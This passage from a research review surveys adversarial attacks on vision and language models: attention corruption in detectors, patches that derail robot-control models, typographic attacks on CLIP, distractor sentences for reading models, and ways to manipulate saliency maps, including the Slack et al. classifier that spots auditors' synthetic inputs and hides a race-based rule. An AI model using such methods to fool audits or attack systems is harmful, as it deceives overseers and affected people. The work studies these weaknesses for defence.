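The table shows mAP on the 5,000 validation photographs of COCO, a standard object-detection dataset. DINO is a more recent detector with deformable attention, in which each token attends to only a few points, whose positions are computed from the token itself. A single patch can't easily capture all the attention in such a model, but the corruption attack still applies because those few points also have attention weights.

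| Detector | No change | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack (AFOG) | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Permutation | Peak suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR with ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 4.1 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| DINO with Swin-L | 56.8 | 56.2 | 7.3 | 4.73 | 1.44 | 9.22 | 1.59 |

AFOG, the earlier attack, used the same budget and number of steps but targeted the detector's output. Jayasundara and colleagues also confirmed that the softmax makes the attack less effective. Dispersion left DETR with an mAP of 7.96 when they targeted the attention weights, compared with 0.97 when they targeted the scores.

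### Does the corrupted attention cause the errors?

Because four such different corruptions all worked, Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself. But damage to the values could also explain the result. Perturbing the pixels changes the features that the convolutional network passes to the encoder, and the queries, keys and values all come from these features. An attack that changes the features enough to scramble the scores in the last layer has probably damaged the values as well.

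Suppose that a token attends to two others with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and that the evidence for a cat in their values is 1.0 and 0. The token receives 0.9. An attack aimed at the weights changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, but it also lowers the first value to 0.4, so the token receives only 0.2. Restoring the original weights would raise this to 0.36, while restoring the original value would raise it to 0.5, so the change in the value did more harm than the change in the weights.

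The same test would work on a real detector. Researchers could record the attention weights for the original picture and have the detector use them in place of its own when it processes the attacked picture. If most of the detections came back, the corrupted weights would be the main cause of the failure. If few came back, the damage would be mostly in the features. It would also be useful to run the reverse test, processing the original picture with the attacked picture's weights, because the original weights carry some information about the original picture, such as which tokens belong to the same object.

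None of Jayasundara and colleagues' ablations does this. They vary the layer attacked, the budget, the number of steps and whether the attack targets attention before or after the softmax. Attacking the last layer was most effective and attacking the third was least effective, with an mAP of 7.36. The last layer feeds the decoder directly, so corrupted weights there could do the most harm. But an attack on that layer's scores also has to work through the features from all the earlier layers, so both explanations predict a strong effect.

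The comparison with random noise doesn't settle the question either, because random noise rarely changes features in a harmful direction. A closer comparison would be an attack that changes the last layer's values by the same amount without changing its scores. Jayasundara and colleagues leave tracing how corrupted attention affects the predictions to future work.

Lovisotto and colleagues came closer to such a test with their patches on DETR. They replaced the one token the attack had targeted with the same token from the unpatched picture and left the others unchanged. With ResNet-101, this raised mAP from 2.1 to 50.7 for the patch aimed only at attention, almost as high as without a patch. For the patch aimed only at the output, mAP rose only from 31.8 to 33.4.

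Almost all the damage from the attention patch therefore came from a single token. The encoder had at least 625 tokens, so an average token gets at most 0.16% of the attention. With such a small share, the token could hardly have disrupted the detection of objects all over the picture unless its value was enormous. The rise in attention was therefore probably necessary, but this isn't proof, because replacing the token restored its value as well as its key. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that DETR is fragile at this point because the convolutional network produces large activations, which could also make the value large. Replacing only the key would separate the effect of the attention from the effect of the value.

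The case for attention playing a causal role is therefore stronger for patches than for imperceptible perturbations, which change the features everywhere. In both cases, the model still computes the attention scores and the softmax correctly, but a successful attack on attention stops useful evidence from reaching the tokens where it is needed. When an attack reverses a non-robust feature instead, the evidence reaches those tokens but supports the wrong class.

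### Attention shifts that nobody aimed for

Attention can also shift under attacks with a different goal. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked π0, a model that controls a robot arm using camera pictures and a written instruction. They placed a patch on the robot's gripper, covering about 2% of the wrist camera's picture. π0 turns random noise into a movement in ten steps, and they designed the patch to disrupt the first step. The patch made the robot fail at 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do, compared with 3.7% for a random patch. In the five episodes they traced, the robot closed its gripper almost immediately, long before it was near any object.

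For one of the tasks, picking up a black bowl, Tae and Lee measured how the token for the word "bowl" distributed its attention over the wrist camera's picture. The area where the patch was placed received 1.7% of this attention without the patch and 28% to 33% with it. An even spread would give it 3.5%. The measured figures are averages over all layers and heads, for one word and three early moments of one failed attempt. Tae and Lee didn't test whether the robot would have succeeded if "bowl" had kept its normal attention.

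Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, saw a similar shift in another robot model, OpenVLA. Their patch changed the picture's representation before it reached the model's attention layers for text and images. The attention of three sampled words moved to the patch in the first layer and shifted similarly in the last. A patch of random noise hardly changed the first-layer attention, but it raised the robot's failure rate, for example from 14.1% to 34.8% on one set of tasks. If the three words are typical, the robot can fail without a visible shift in attention. Xu and colleagues show these shifts in pictures and give no measurements.

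These cases also qualify the finding that ordinary attacks make little use of attention. Each step may act more through the values than through the attention weights, but over hundreds or thousands of steps the weights can still change substantially. AFOG targets a detector's output and takes only ten steps, yet it disrupts the encoder's attention as a side effect.

### Where does the lost attention go?

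Attention weights add up to 1, so if one part of a picture loses attention, other parts must gain it. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, worked out how much each part should gain. They consider an attack that changes only the region with the most attention, and assume that the scores of all other tokens stay the same. If the region's share falls from m to m′, the softmax multiplies every other token's share by

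(1 − m′) / (1 − m).

The parts that already had the most attention therefore gain the most.

They tested this on 1,000 pictures with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that answers questions about images, by attacking the tenth of each picture that received the most attention. That tenth's share of the attention fell from about 39% to 20%, converted from their averages per token. The formula predicts that the next tenth's share will rise from 10% to about 13%, and the rest of the picture's from 51% to about 68%. The measured shares were 14% and 65%.

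The formula was less accurate for individual pictures. The correlation between the predicted and measured changes was 0.41, so the predictions account for about a sixth of the variation in the measured changes. When Kwak and colleagues attacked a random region instead, the correlation disappeared.

Kwak and colleagues used the result to decide where to place a perturbation, not as a target for it. Their attack takes an attention map from Qwen3-VL-8B and starts with the brightest region, then moves to the next brightest, where the attention is likely to go. In each region, it makes the picture resemble a chosen text according to several versions of CLIP. This got Gemini 3 Pro to give the chosen description for 35% of pictures, compared with 25% for the best earlier method. The gain shows that the map is a useful guide to sensitive regions, even for a different model. The researchers couldn't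 observe Gemini's attention, so they couldn't confirm that the attack works by shifting it.

### Does the design of the attention layer matter?

Dispersion is the most damaging corruption for DETR, but widely spread attention was associated with greater robustness in vision transformers that locate abnormal areas in brain scans. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) sorted the scans into five groups by how many other tokens each token drew on in the last layer. PGD reduced accuracy least in the groups with the widest spread. This is a correlation between groups of images, and those scans may be easier for other reasons. The two results can both be true, because a detector that has learned to rely on focused attention may fail when an attack flattens it, while another model may have learned to use evidence from many places.

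A newer design, differential attention, makes attention more focused. Each head computes two sets of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, and subtracts part of one from the other, so that its output is

(A₁ − λA₂)V,

where V holds the values and λ usually starts at 0.8. Any attention to irrelevant tokens that appears in both sets largely cancels out. One might expect the subtraction to cancel adversarial perturbations as well.

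Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, show that it can do the reverse. If a perturbation changes both sets by the same amount, the difference between them changes by only 0.2 times that amount when they move in the same direction, but by 1.8 times when they move in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposite directions, because the subtraction sharpens attention most when A₁ is high where A₂ is low. In small networks trained on CIFAR images, the two gradients pointed in opposing directions most of the time.

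Single-layer networks with differential attention were easier to fool than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1/255, the attack's success rate rose from 41% when λ started at 0.5 to 85% when it started at 0.8. It then fell to 42% at 0.95, although by the calculation above it should have kept rising with λ. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that too much subtraction also cancels part of the perturbation's effect.

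At a budget of 1/255, however, deeper networks with differential attention resisted attacks better than ordinary vision transformers of the same depth. The proposed explanation is that each layer removes some of the disturbance common to both sets of attention weights, so more of it cancels as layers are added. At 4/255 the advantage was gone, and attacks fooled both designs most of the time.

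## Can what a model appears to rely on be changed without changing its answer?

A classifier's answer and its saliency map come from the same network, but they are different functions of the input, so an attacker can try to change one without changing the other. Researchers have changed the map while keeping the answer, by altering either the picture or the model. They have also changed the answer while keeping the map.

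### Changing the picture

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for perturbations that change a saliency map as much as possible without changing the label. Like PGD, their attack takes small steps, 300 in all, but each step increases the difference between the old and new maps rather than increasing the loss. It then returns the picture whose map changed most, out of those that kept their label. One version lowers the scores of the pixels that originally scored highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third raises the scores in a region the attacker picks.

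The attack was tested on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, labelled correctly. It targeted plain gradient maps and two related methods of showing which parts of an image the network appears to rely on. In one example, changing each colour value by at most 8 brightness steps moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. None of the attacks changed the predicted label, and the network's confidence hardly changed.

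Some of this instability occurs even without an attack. After random changes of 8 brightness steps, on average fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000. Unlike the attacks, though, the random changes left the overall shape of the maps much the same.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match one they had chosen. Their attack minimises

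‖h(x + δ) − target map‖² + γ · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the map, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two terms. They took pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one until its map copied the other's, so that a picture of a dog, for example, got the map of a picture of a cat. They did this for 100 pictures with each of six explanation methods. VGG-16 gave every altered picture its original label, and its output typically moved by only about 0.001. In one demonstration, the map spelled out a sentence stating that someone had manipulated it.

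An attacker doesn't need a model's weights to change its explanation maps while keeping its answer the same. The attack in *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) uses only the model's predictions and maps, takes a single step, and works on both ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that attackers can also steer CLIP's maps towards a target without changing its predictions.

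### Why a map can turn so sharply

A gradient map depends on the slope of the network's output, and the answer depends on its value. A function can have the same value at two neighbouring points and very different slopes. Take

f = x + sin(100y)/100.

| y | f | Slope in x | Slope in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 1 |
| π/200 (about 0.016) | x + 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| π/100 (about 0.031) | x | 1 | −1 |

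Moving y from 0 to π/100 leaves f unchanged but flips its slope in y from +1 to −1. A map that keeps the gradient's sign then shows y as evidence against the class instead of for it. A map that uses only the gradient's size looks the same at both points. Halfway between them, the slope is zero and y disappears from this second map, although f has risen by only 0.01.

The map gives the correct slope at all three points. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that under their attacks the saliency map still measures the network's sensitivity to tiny changes, and that the network is fragile, not the map. But sensitivity to tiny changes isn't the same as reliance. Changing y can't change f by more than 0.02, while changing x can change it by any amount. At y = 0 a gradient map gives the two inputs equal scores, so it exaggerates the importance of y even before an attack.

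Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a limit on how far a map can change. All inputs with the same output form a surface (in the example, a wavy line), and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. The gradient therefore turns when the surface bends. For two points p and q on the surface,

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q),

where h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the strongest curvature nearby, and d is the distance between the points along the surface.

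In the example, the curvature reaches 100 and the distance along the wavy line is about 0.038, so the bound allows a change of 3.8. Two directions of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so this bound doesn't exclude any change in direction. The actual change is 1.41, which is a turn of 90 degrees. For the gentler function x + sin(y), the curvature is at most 1, so moving the same distance could change the direction by at most 0.038.

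Many image classifiers use ReLU in their layers, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so its graph has a corner at zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the output of such a network consists of flat pieces, so the gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the edges. A small perturbation can move an image across several edges while the output barely changes.

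The proposed remedy is to round off the corners. Softplus is a smooth substitute for ReLU:

log(1 + e^(βz)) / β.

Softplus is almost identical to ReLU when β is large, and becomes smoother as β decreases. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the curvature is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights. They therefore compute the map with β around 1 but still use the original network for the answer. This recovered the original maps of manipulated pictures for all six methods. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also much less successful, though they still had some effect.

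The proof covers only gradient maps, and the constant may be large. A smoothed map also describes a slightly different network from the one that gives the answer, so it can be stable without showing more accurately what the original network relies on.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training, which is meant to make a model's answers robust, can make its saliency maps change more under perturbations that keep the prediction the same. Adding a smoothing step inside the network reduced this effect.

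### Retraining the model

Someone can also make the map misleading by changing the model. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) further trained three ImageNet classifiers, adding a term to the loss that rewarded misleading maps while the ordinary term rewarded correct labels. In one version, the added term rewarded maps that highlighted the border of every picture.

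The table shows the results when the extra term used Grad-CAM. The last column gives the share of 10,000 test photographs whose maps were close enough to the border pattern to meet a threshold that Heo and colleagues chose.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Misleading maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

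They also tried to swap the maps for two classes in pictures that contained both an elephant and a fire engine. With ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM map for "elephant" moved to the fire engine in 76% of pictures, and the map for "fire engine" moved to the elephant in 87.5%. The swap almost never worked with DenseNet-121.

Retraining could have changed what the networks rely on, in which case the new maps might be accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this with a version of DenseNet-121 that they had retrained to hide the areas its maps originally marked as most important. They disrupted parts of 10,000 pictures, starting with the parts that a map scored highest, and measured how much the class score fell. The scores of the original and retrained networks fell almost identically when they used the original network's maps. Using the retrained network's maps lowered the scores less than picking parts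 at random did. The retrained network therefore still relied on much the same parts of the picture, and its own maps were worse than random at finding them.

Grad-CAM passed the sanity checks described earlier, which test whether a map depends on the trained weights. The retrained networks' maps depend on the weights too, because retraining changed the weights to produce those maps.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why what a model appears to rely on can be changed without changing its answers. The paper treats real data as a surface within the space of all possible inputs. A model's answers on that surface don't determine its slopes at right angles to the surface, so someone can choose those slopes without changing any answer on real data. In the tilted classifier described earlier, for example, the weight on the second input never affects an ordinary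 answer, but a gradient map would mark that input as ten times as important as the first.

### Hiding a biased rule

LIME and a similar method called SHAP explain a classifier's answers without using gradients. They fit a simple linear model to the classifier's answers on altered inputs and use the linear model's weights as the explanation. When the data is a table of facts about people, LIME adds random noise to the values, and SHAP replaces some of them with typical values from the data. Both methods therefore run the classifier on people who don't exist, often with combinations of values that no real person would have.

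Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that first estimates whether its input is a real record or one that an explanation method has made up. It then applies a biased rule to real records and a harmless rule to made-up ones.

One test used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased rule labelled defendants as high risk based only on race, and the harmless rule used an invented feature unrelated to race. The classifier gave every real defendant in the test set the same answer as the biased rule, but LIME ranked the invented feature first for all of them. For one defendant, LIME's weight on race changed from −0.42 to 0, and its weight on the invented feature changed from 0 to 0.42.

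The version designed for SHAP was less successful. Race was no longer ranked as the most important feature for 84% of defendants, and the classifier gave the same answer as the racial rule for 91% of all defendants. The trick depends on recognising made-up records. When the part of the classifier that did this was too inaccurate, both methods ranked race as the most important feature.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated this attack to test AXE, a way of scoring explanations. AXE ranked the correct explanation above the misleading ones every time.

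### Misleading maps that look realistic

A map that highlights only a thin border might make an inspector suspicious. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, therefore designed a border pattern that covers 28 of the map's 49 cells and is about as spread out as the maps of networks trained with human guidance. They trained networks to tell real irises from six kinds of fake or abnormal ones, such as printouts and textured contact lenses. Networks trained to produce the border pattern were 97.7% accurate, compared with 97.2% for networks trained to highlight areas that people had marked as useful.

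Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For example, if "dog" has a logit of 1.0 and "cat" has 0.9, a retrained network could add 5 to both in response to the picture's border. The probabilities would stay the same, but the Grad-CAM map for "dog" would now highlight the border, because the border raises the logit for "dog". To prevent this, Piland and colleagues replace the logit in the Grad-CAM formula with the difference between it and the average of the other logits, so anything that raises all the logits equally cancels out.

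On unmanipulated ImageNet classifiers, the new maps were almost identical to ordinary Grad-CAM maps. The next table shows how much each kind of map changed when the researchers retrained the classifiers to mislead. It gives the mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Difference from the average logit |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.102 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 | 0.057 |
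| Inception v3 | 0.255 | 0.040 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.111 | 0.115 |

The remedy helped with three of the four networks. These figures measure only whether the map stayed the same, not whether it was correct. Piland and colleagues rejected tests that remove or restore parts of the picture because they considered them unsuitable for this kind of attack, so their results leave open whether the retrained networks still relied on the same regions. A network trained to mislead the new map directly would be a harder test of the remedy.

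### Telling a changed picture from a changed model

When an attacker alters a picture, removing the perturbation returns the map to normal. Cleaning the picture doesn't help with a retrained model, because the model produces misleading maps even for unaltered pictures, including ones it has never processed before.

An inspector with a trusted copy of the model can check for altered weights by running the same unaltered picture through both versions. If the saliency maps differ sharply, the weights are responsible rather than the picture. But Heo and colleagues point out that a regulator usually has neither the original model nor its training data. They also added random noise to the weights of a retrained network, which neither exposed nor undid the manipulation.

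### Changing the answer and keeping the map

When the map changes but the answer doesn't, it can be hard to tell whether the new map is wrong. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, point out that the perturbations used by Ghorbani's group may add stronger evidence for the same class in a new place, in which case the new map would be accurate.

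They avoided this problem by using a patch, because the cause of the wrong answer must then lie inside it. The patch covered 8.2% of the picture, in a corner away from the main object. They designed it to produce a randomly chosen label while keeping the Grad-CAM map for that label dark inside the patch. The table compares it with an ordinary patch. "Heat" is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the patch, which would be 8.2% for an even map.

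| Network | Ordinary patch: target label | Ordinary patch: heat | Hidden patch: target label | Hidden patch: heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

Hiding the patch made it harder to produce one particular label. When any wrong label would do, the hidden patch changed VGG-19's answer on more than 99.9% of pictures and received only 2.6% of the heat.

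An attack can also change the label while keeping the map close to the original, with a perturbation too faint to notice. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) combined a loss that favors a chosen wrong label with one that penalizes any departure from the original picture's map. They attacked ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 with four explanation methods, and between 96% and 100% of the attacks produced the chosen label. For a method that trains a second network to predict which parts of a picture matter, the ResNet-50 maps had an average overlap of 0.93 with the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.29 after ordinary PGD. For a method that searches for the parts whose removal lowers the score, the overlap was 0.65, compared with 0.21. The attack also worked on a classifier for skin diseases, with overlaps above 0.62 for all four methods.

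Zhang and colleagues suggest that both goals are compatible because an explanation method describes only part of what the classifier computes. An image that fooled one method often did not fool a different type of method, so they propose using several methods together.

### What a map can't settle

A system that rejects pictures with unusual maps would reject the manipulated truck, which SqueezeNet labels correctly, and accept pictures that ResNet-50 almost always mislabels. A map alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has labeled a picture correctly.

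Tests that change the input and check the answer are harder to fool, at least when the model itself is trustworthy. Subramanya and colleagues also made maps with the covering test described earlier, using a small black box. They tested GAIN, a network trained with guidance on which regions its Grad-CAM maps should highlight. The hidden patch received 3.2% of the heat on GAIN's Grad-CAM maps but 31.6% on the covering-test maps, almost four times its share of the area. An ordinary patch received 80.4% on the covering-test maps, so the attack had weakened this signal without removing it. Covering the whole patch at once would be a stronger test, because it would remove everything the attacker added.

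Even this kind of test can fail if the model was built to deceive auditors. LIME and SHAP also work by changing the input, and the classifier built by Slack and colleagues detected the changed inputs and gave harmless answers to them. To expose its bias, an auditor would have to use inputs that it can't distinguish from ordinary ones, such as the records of real defendants who differ in race but are otherwise alike.

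## Do stickers, written labels and irrelevant sentences work in the same way?

Some attacks use changes that are easy to see, such as a printed sticker, a handwritten word or an extra sentence. The change takes up little of the input, and a person still gives the right answer. It could mislead a model through a feature the model learned to use, by acting as a second object that competes with the real one, or in some other way. The first two can overlap, because the model picks the competing object only if that object's features count for more in the model's score.

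### A sticker that looks like a toaster to a network

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker that makes image classifiers answer "toaster" in almost any scene. They looked for the patch p that maximises

E[log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))].

Here A rotates and scales the patch as t specifies, then pastes it into a photograph x at location l. E is the average over many random photographs, locations and transformations, so the patch can't depend on one background or position. In one test, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the printed sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence.

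Brown and colleagues explain this by how classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several things but has only one label, so a network has to learn which item is the most salient. They argue that the patch determines the label because it is more salient than any real object. In support, they found that pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well than the patch. They also predicted that an object detector, which can name many things at once, would label the patch a toaster and otherwise work normally.

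Other patches do affect the rest of the scene. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) suggests that one sign on the pavement could stop a car's vision system from detecting pedestrians, cars and street signs. The patch that Lovisotto and colleagues placed in a corner also made DETR miss objects across the picture. But researchers designed these patches to suppress detections, while the prediction was about a patch designed to look like a toaster. So a patch can cause errors without competing for the label, but the toaster sticker may still work by competing for it.

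Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used smaller patches, covering 2% of the picture and none of the main object. Some were made for a single photograph and position, and their pixel values could go beyond the normal range. Moving such a patch by one pixel brought back the original label with high confidence. These patches don't work as objects, because a real object would still be recognisable after moving one pixel.

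Karmon and colleagues then trained patches on 100 photographs at random positions, much as Brown's group had done. The patches worked on new photographs and often looked like miniature versions of the target class, with its fur, eyes or overall shape. With normal pixel values, they produced the target label 74.1% of the time. Patches for "baseball" worked on most kinds of photograph, but patches for "volcano" rarely did. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a volcano is harder to imitate in a small area because its overall structure matters more. A patch that has to work on any photograph seems to need features of the target class, whereas a patch made for one photograph can exploit a quirk.

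They also tested whether patches are salient to the network. They changed 2,800 patched pictures along the gradient until the original label returned or the target label disappeared, and noted which patch-sized block had changed most. Across eight comparisons, that block overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases, and in six of them it did so in less than 1%. A randomly placed block would overlap the patch 2% to 3% of the time. In one example, a sports car that the network had labelled "iPod", the changes were mostly to the front of the car and barely altered the patch.

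Karmon and colleagues take this as evidence against Brown's explanation. But removing the patch also restores the original label, so the patch certainly causes the error. The gradient shows the easiest way to correct the answer, which may be to strengthen the evidence for the car. The result is a better argument against using gradients to locate a patch than against the idea that the patch provides unusually strong evidence.

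In vision transformers, a patch can also draw attention weights to itself. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokens covering a patch differ statistically from those in the rest of the picture. Even if a patch shares features with a toaster, it differs from an ordinary picture of one.

### Written labels

CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with several short descriptions and choosing the best match. In March 2021, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reported that adding a handwritten paper label to the scene could change the result. This attack doesn't require gradients. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes how CLIP classified an apple with a note reading "iPod" as an iPod. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture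 of a meerkat, and CLIP labelled it an iPod with 95.5% confidence.

The researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its name. One responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle made CLIP label the dog a piggy bank. CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions, and reading helps with this task because the words on a sign or a book cover are often related to the caption.

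The effect is common. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five CLIP models on four sets of pictures containing misleading words. The models named the written word in 31% to 53% of the pictures, and the largest model was not consistently better than the smallest. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 models that handle both images and text, in which misleading words reduced accuracy by 26% on average.

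To trace how the written word reaches CLIP's answer, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the word from the model's class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the word appeared suddenly in the second half of the network, just after a few attention heads that give an unusually large share of their attention to text. One of these heads also attended more to some ordinary photographs, many of which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices.

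To test whether these heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues changed the heads' attention weights. In each head, they set how much attention the class token gives itself and scaled its attention to the picture to make up the rest. The attack weakened when they reduced attention to the picture and strengthened when they increased it. (The studies of attacks on object detectors described earlier included no such test.) Switching off at most a tenth of all heads raised accuracy on ImageNet pictures with written labels on them by 17 to 22 percentage points and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one point.

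Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, traced the connections between parts of the network as well as the parts themselves. They ran CLIP on pairs of pictures, one with a written word and one without. For each connection, they replaced the signal from the labelled picture with the signal from the unlabelled one, and discarded the connection if this made little difference to the score for the written word. The remaining connections form a circuit that is enough to produce the wrong answer. They then calculated how the word typically changes the signals in this circuit and subtracted that change when CLIP processed new pictures.

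| ImageNet pictures with large written words | Before | After suppressing the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP names the object | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| The attack succeeds | 39.1% | 2.8% |

On pictures without words, CLIP named the object 57.0% of the time before the intervention and 55.8% after it. Suppressing random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect. Most of the lost accuracy came back, so the network must still have held evidence for the object while the word was determining the answer.

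With written labels, there is good causal evidence that the model is using a feature it learned in training. Whether its answer counts as a malfunction depends partly on the question. The picture does contain the word "iPod", and a model choosing from single-word labels cannot answer "an apple with a note on it". Better-worded descriptions reduce the errors considerably. By contrast, reading has little use in a model that diagnoses skin lesions. Hufe and colleagues found that written words lowered the accuracy of one such model by up to 22%, and that removing the reading heads improved its accuracy even on unaltered pictures, in three of four collections.

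Newer models that answer questions about pictures are harder to correct this way. Liu and colleagues switched off similar heads in the image-processing parts of seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 families. On pictures with misleading words, accuracy rose by only 0 to 1.7 points, for example from 70.1% to 71.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. Their method keeps the word out of the class token, but many of these models pass the tokens for every part of the picture to the language model, which can still get the word from them.

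Written words and small pixel changes remain separate weaknesses. In an example from *Pixels still beat text*, a sticker reading "BIRD" made CLIP label a dog as a bird, and a small change to the pixels then switched the label to "frog". Putting the same sticker on a picture of a bird made it easier for CLIP to label the picture correctly, but did not protect against pixel changes.

### What counts as a small change to a text?

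An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a paragraph. Researchers therefore limit the number of words an attacker may change, require the text to keep its meaning, or allow only additions that don't change the correct answer.

Word-substitution attacks combine the first two limits. TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues published in 2019, measures how much a classifier's score depends on each word by removing the words one at a time. It then replaces the most important words with near-synonyms until the label changes. A classifier of film reviews might treat "terrific" as strong evidence of a good review and "first-rate" as weak evidence, perhaps because "first-rate" was rare in its training data. Replacing "terrific" with "first-rate" would then remove evidence that the classifier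 was trained to use, though a reader would notice no difference.

It is hard to check that an altered text still means the same thing. Attackers often replace words with others that have similar vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which words occur. But words with different meanings can have similar contexts. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) even uses words with similar vectors to change a question's meaning, for example by replacing "ABC" with "NBC". In 2020 John Morris and colleagues examined two word-substitution attacks and found that the altered texts often didn't preserve the meaning, and that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the limits to prevent this, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Much of the models' apparent weakness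 had come from texts that a person might also have judged differently.

### A sentence that almost answers the question

Jia and Liang avoided this problem by adding a sentence and leaving the original text alone. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. One question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The correct answer is John Elway, but a leading model answered "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback of that name with jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

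A program makes these sentences by changing names, numbers and other key words in the question and generating an answer of the right type. It then combines the changed question and the generated answer into a statement. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer. The next table gives average F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

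| | Original paragraph | One random added sentence | Worst of up to five added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The last column exaggerates the effect on people, because with five attempts someone is likely to make a mistake anyway. When people answered incorrectly, their answer came from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

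The added sentence therefore competes with the real passage, and it seems to mislead the models because it shares words with the question. The models were more likely to answer correctly when the real passage also contained an exact phrase from the question. They also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves less overlap between the question and the added sentence. Word overlap is a useful clue in ordinary paragraphs, which rarely contain a sentence that nearly repeats the question but is about something else.

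Jia and Liang contrast their attacks on reading models with attacks on images. An image classifier is too sensitive, because it gives different answers to two pictures that mean the same to a person. The reading models were too stable, because they treated two sentences with different meanings as the same. In both cases, though, the model may be following a pattern that usually predicts the right answer.

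Overlap with the question doesn't fully explain why added text misleads models. In another version of the attack, a search program added ten words in any order, choosing from common words and words in the question, and the average score of four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When the program could use only common words, the score still fell to 46.1, although the added text made no sense and had little in common with the question. These strings also transferred less well between models than the grammatical sentences did. One string-based attack reduced its target's score to 7.6, but the other three models still scored 54 to 61. This suggests that the nonsense works partly by exploiting quirks of a particular model, while the sentences exploit a habit that the models share.

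One of the models apparently still relied on word overlap after it was retrained with added sentences. Retraining raised its score on the original attack from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang put the sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers. It seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and certain names.

### Cats and mathematics

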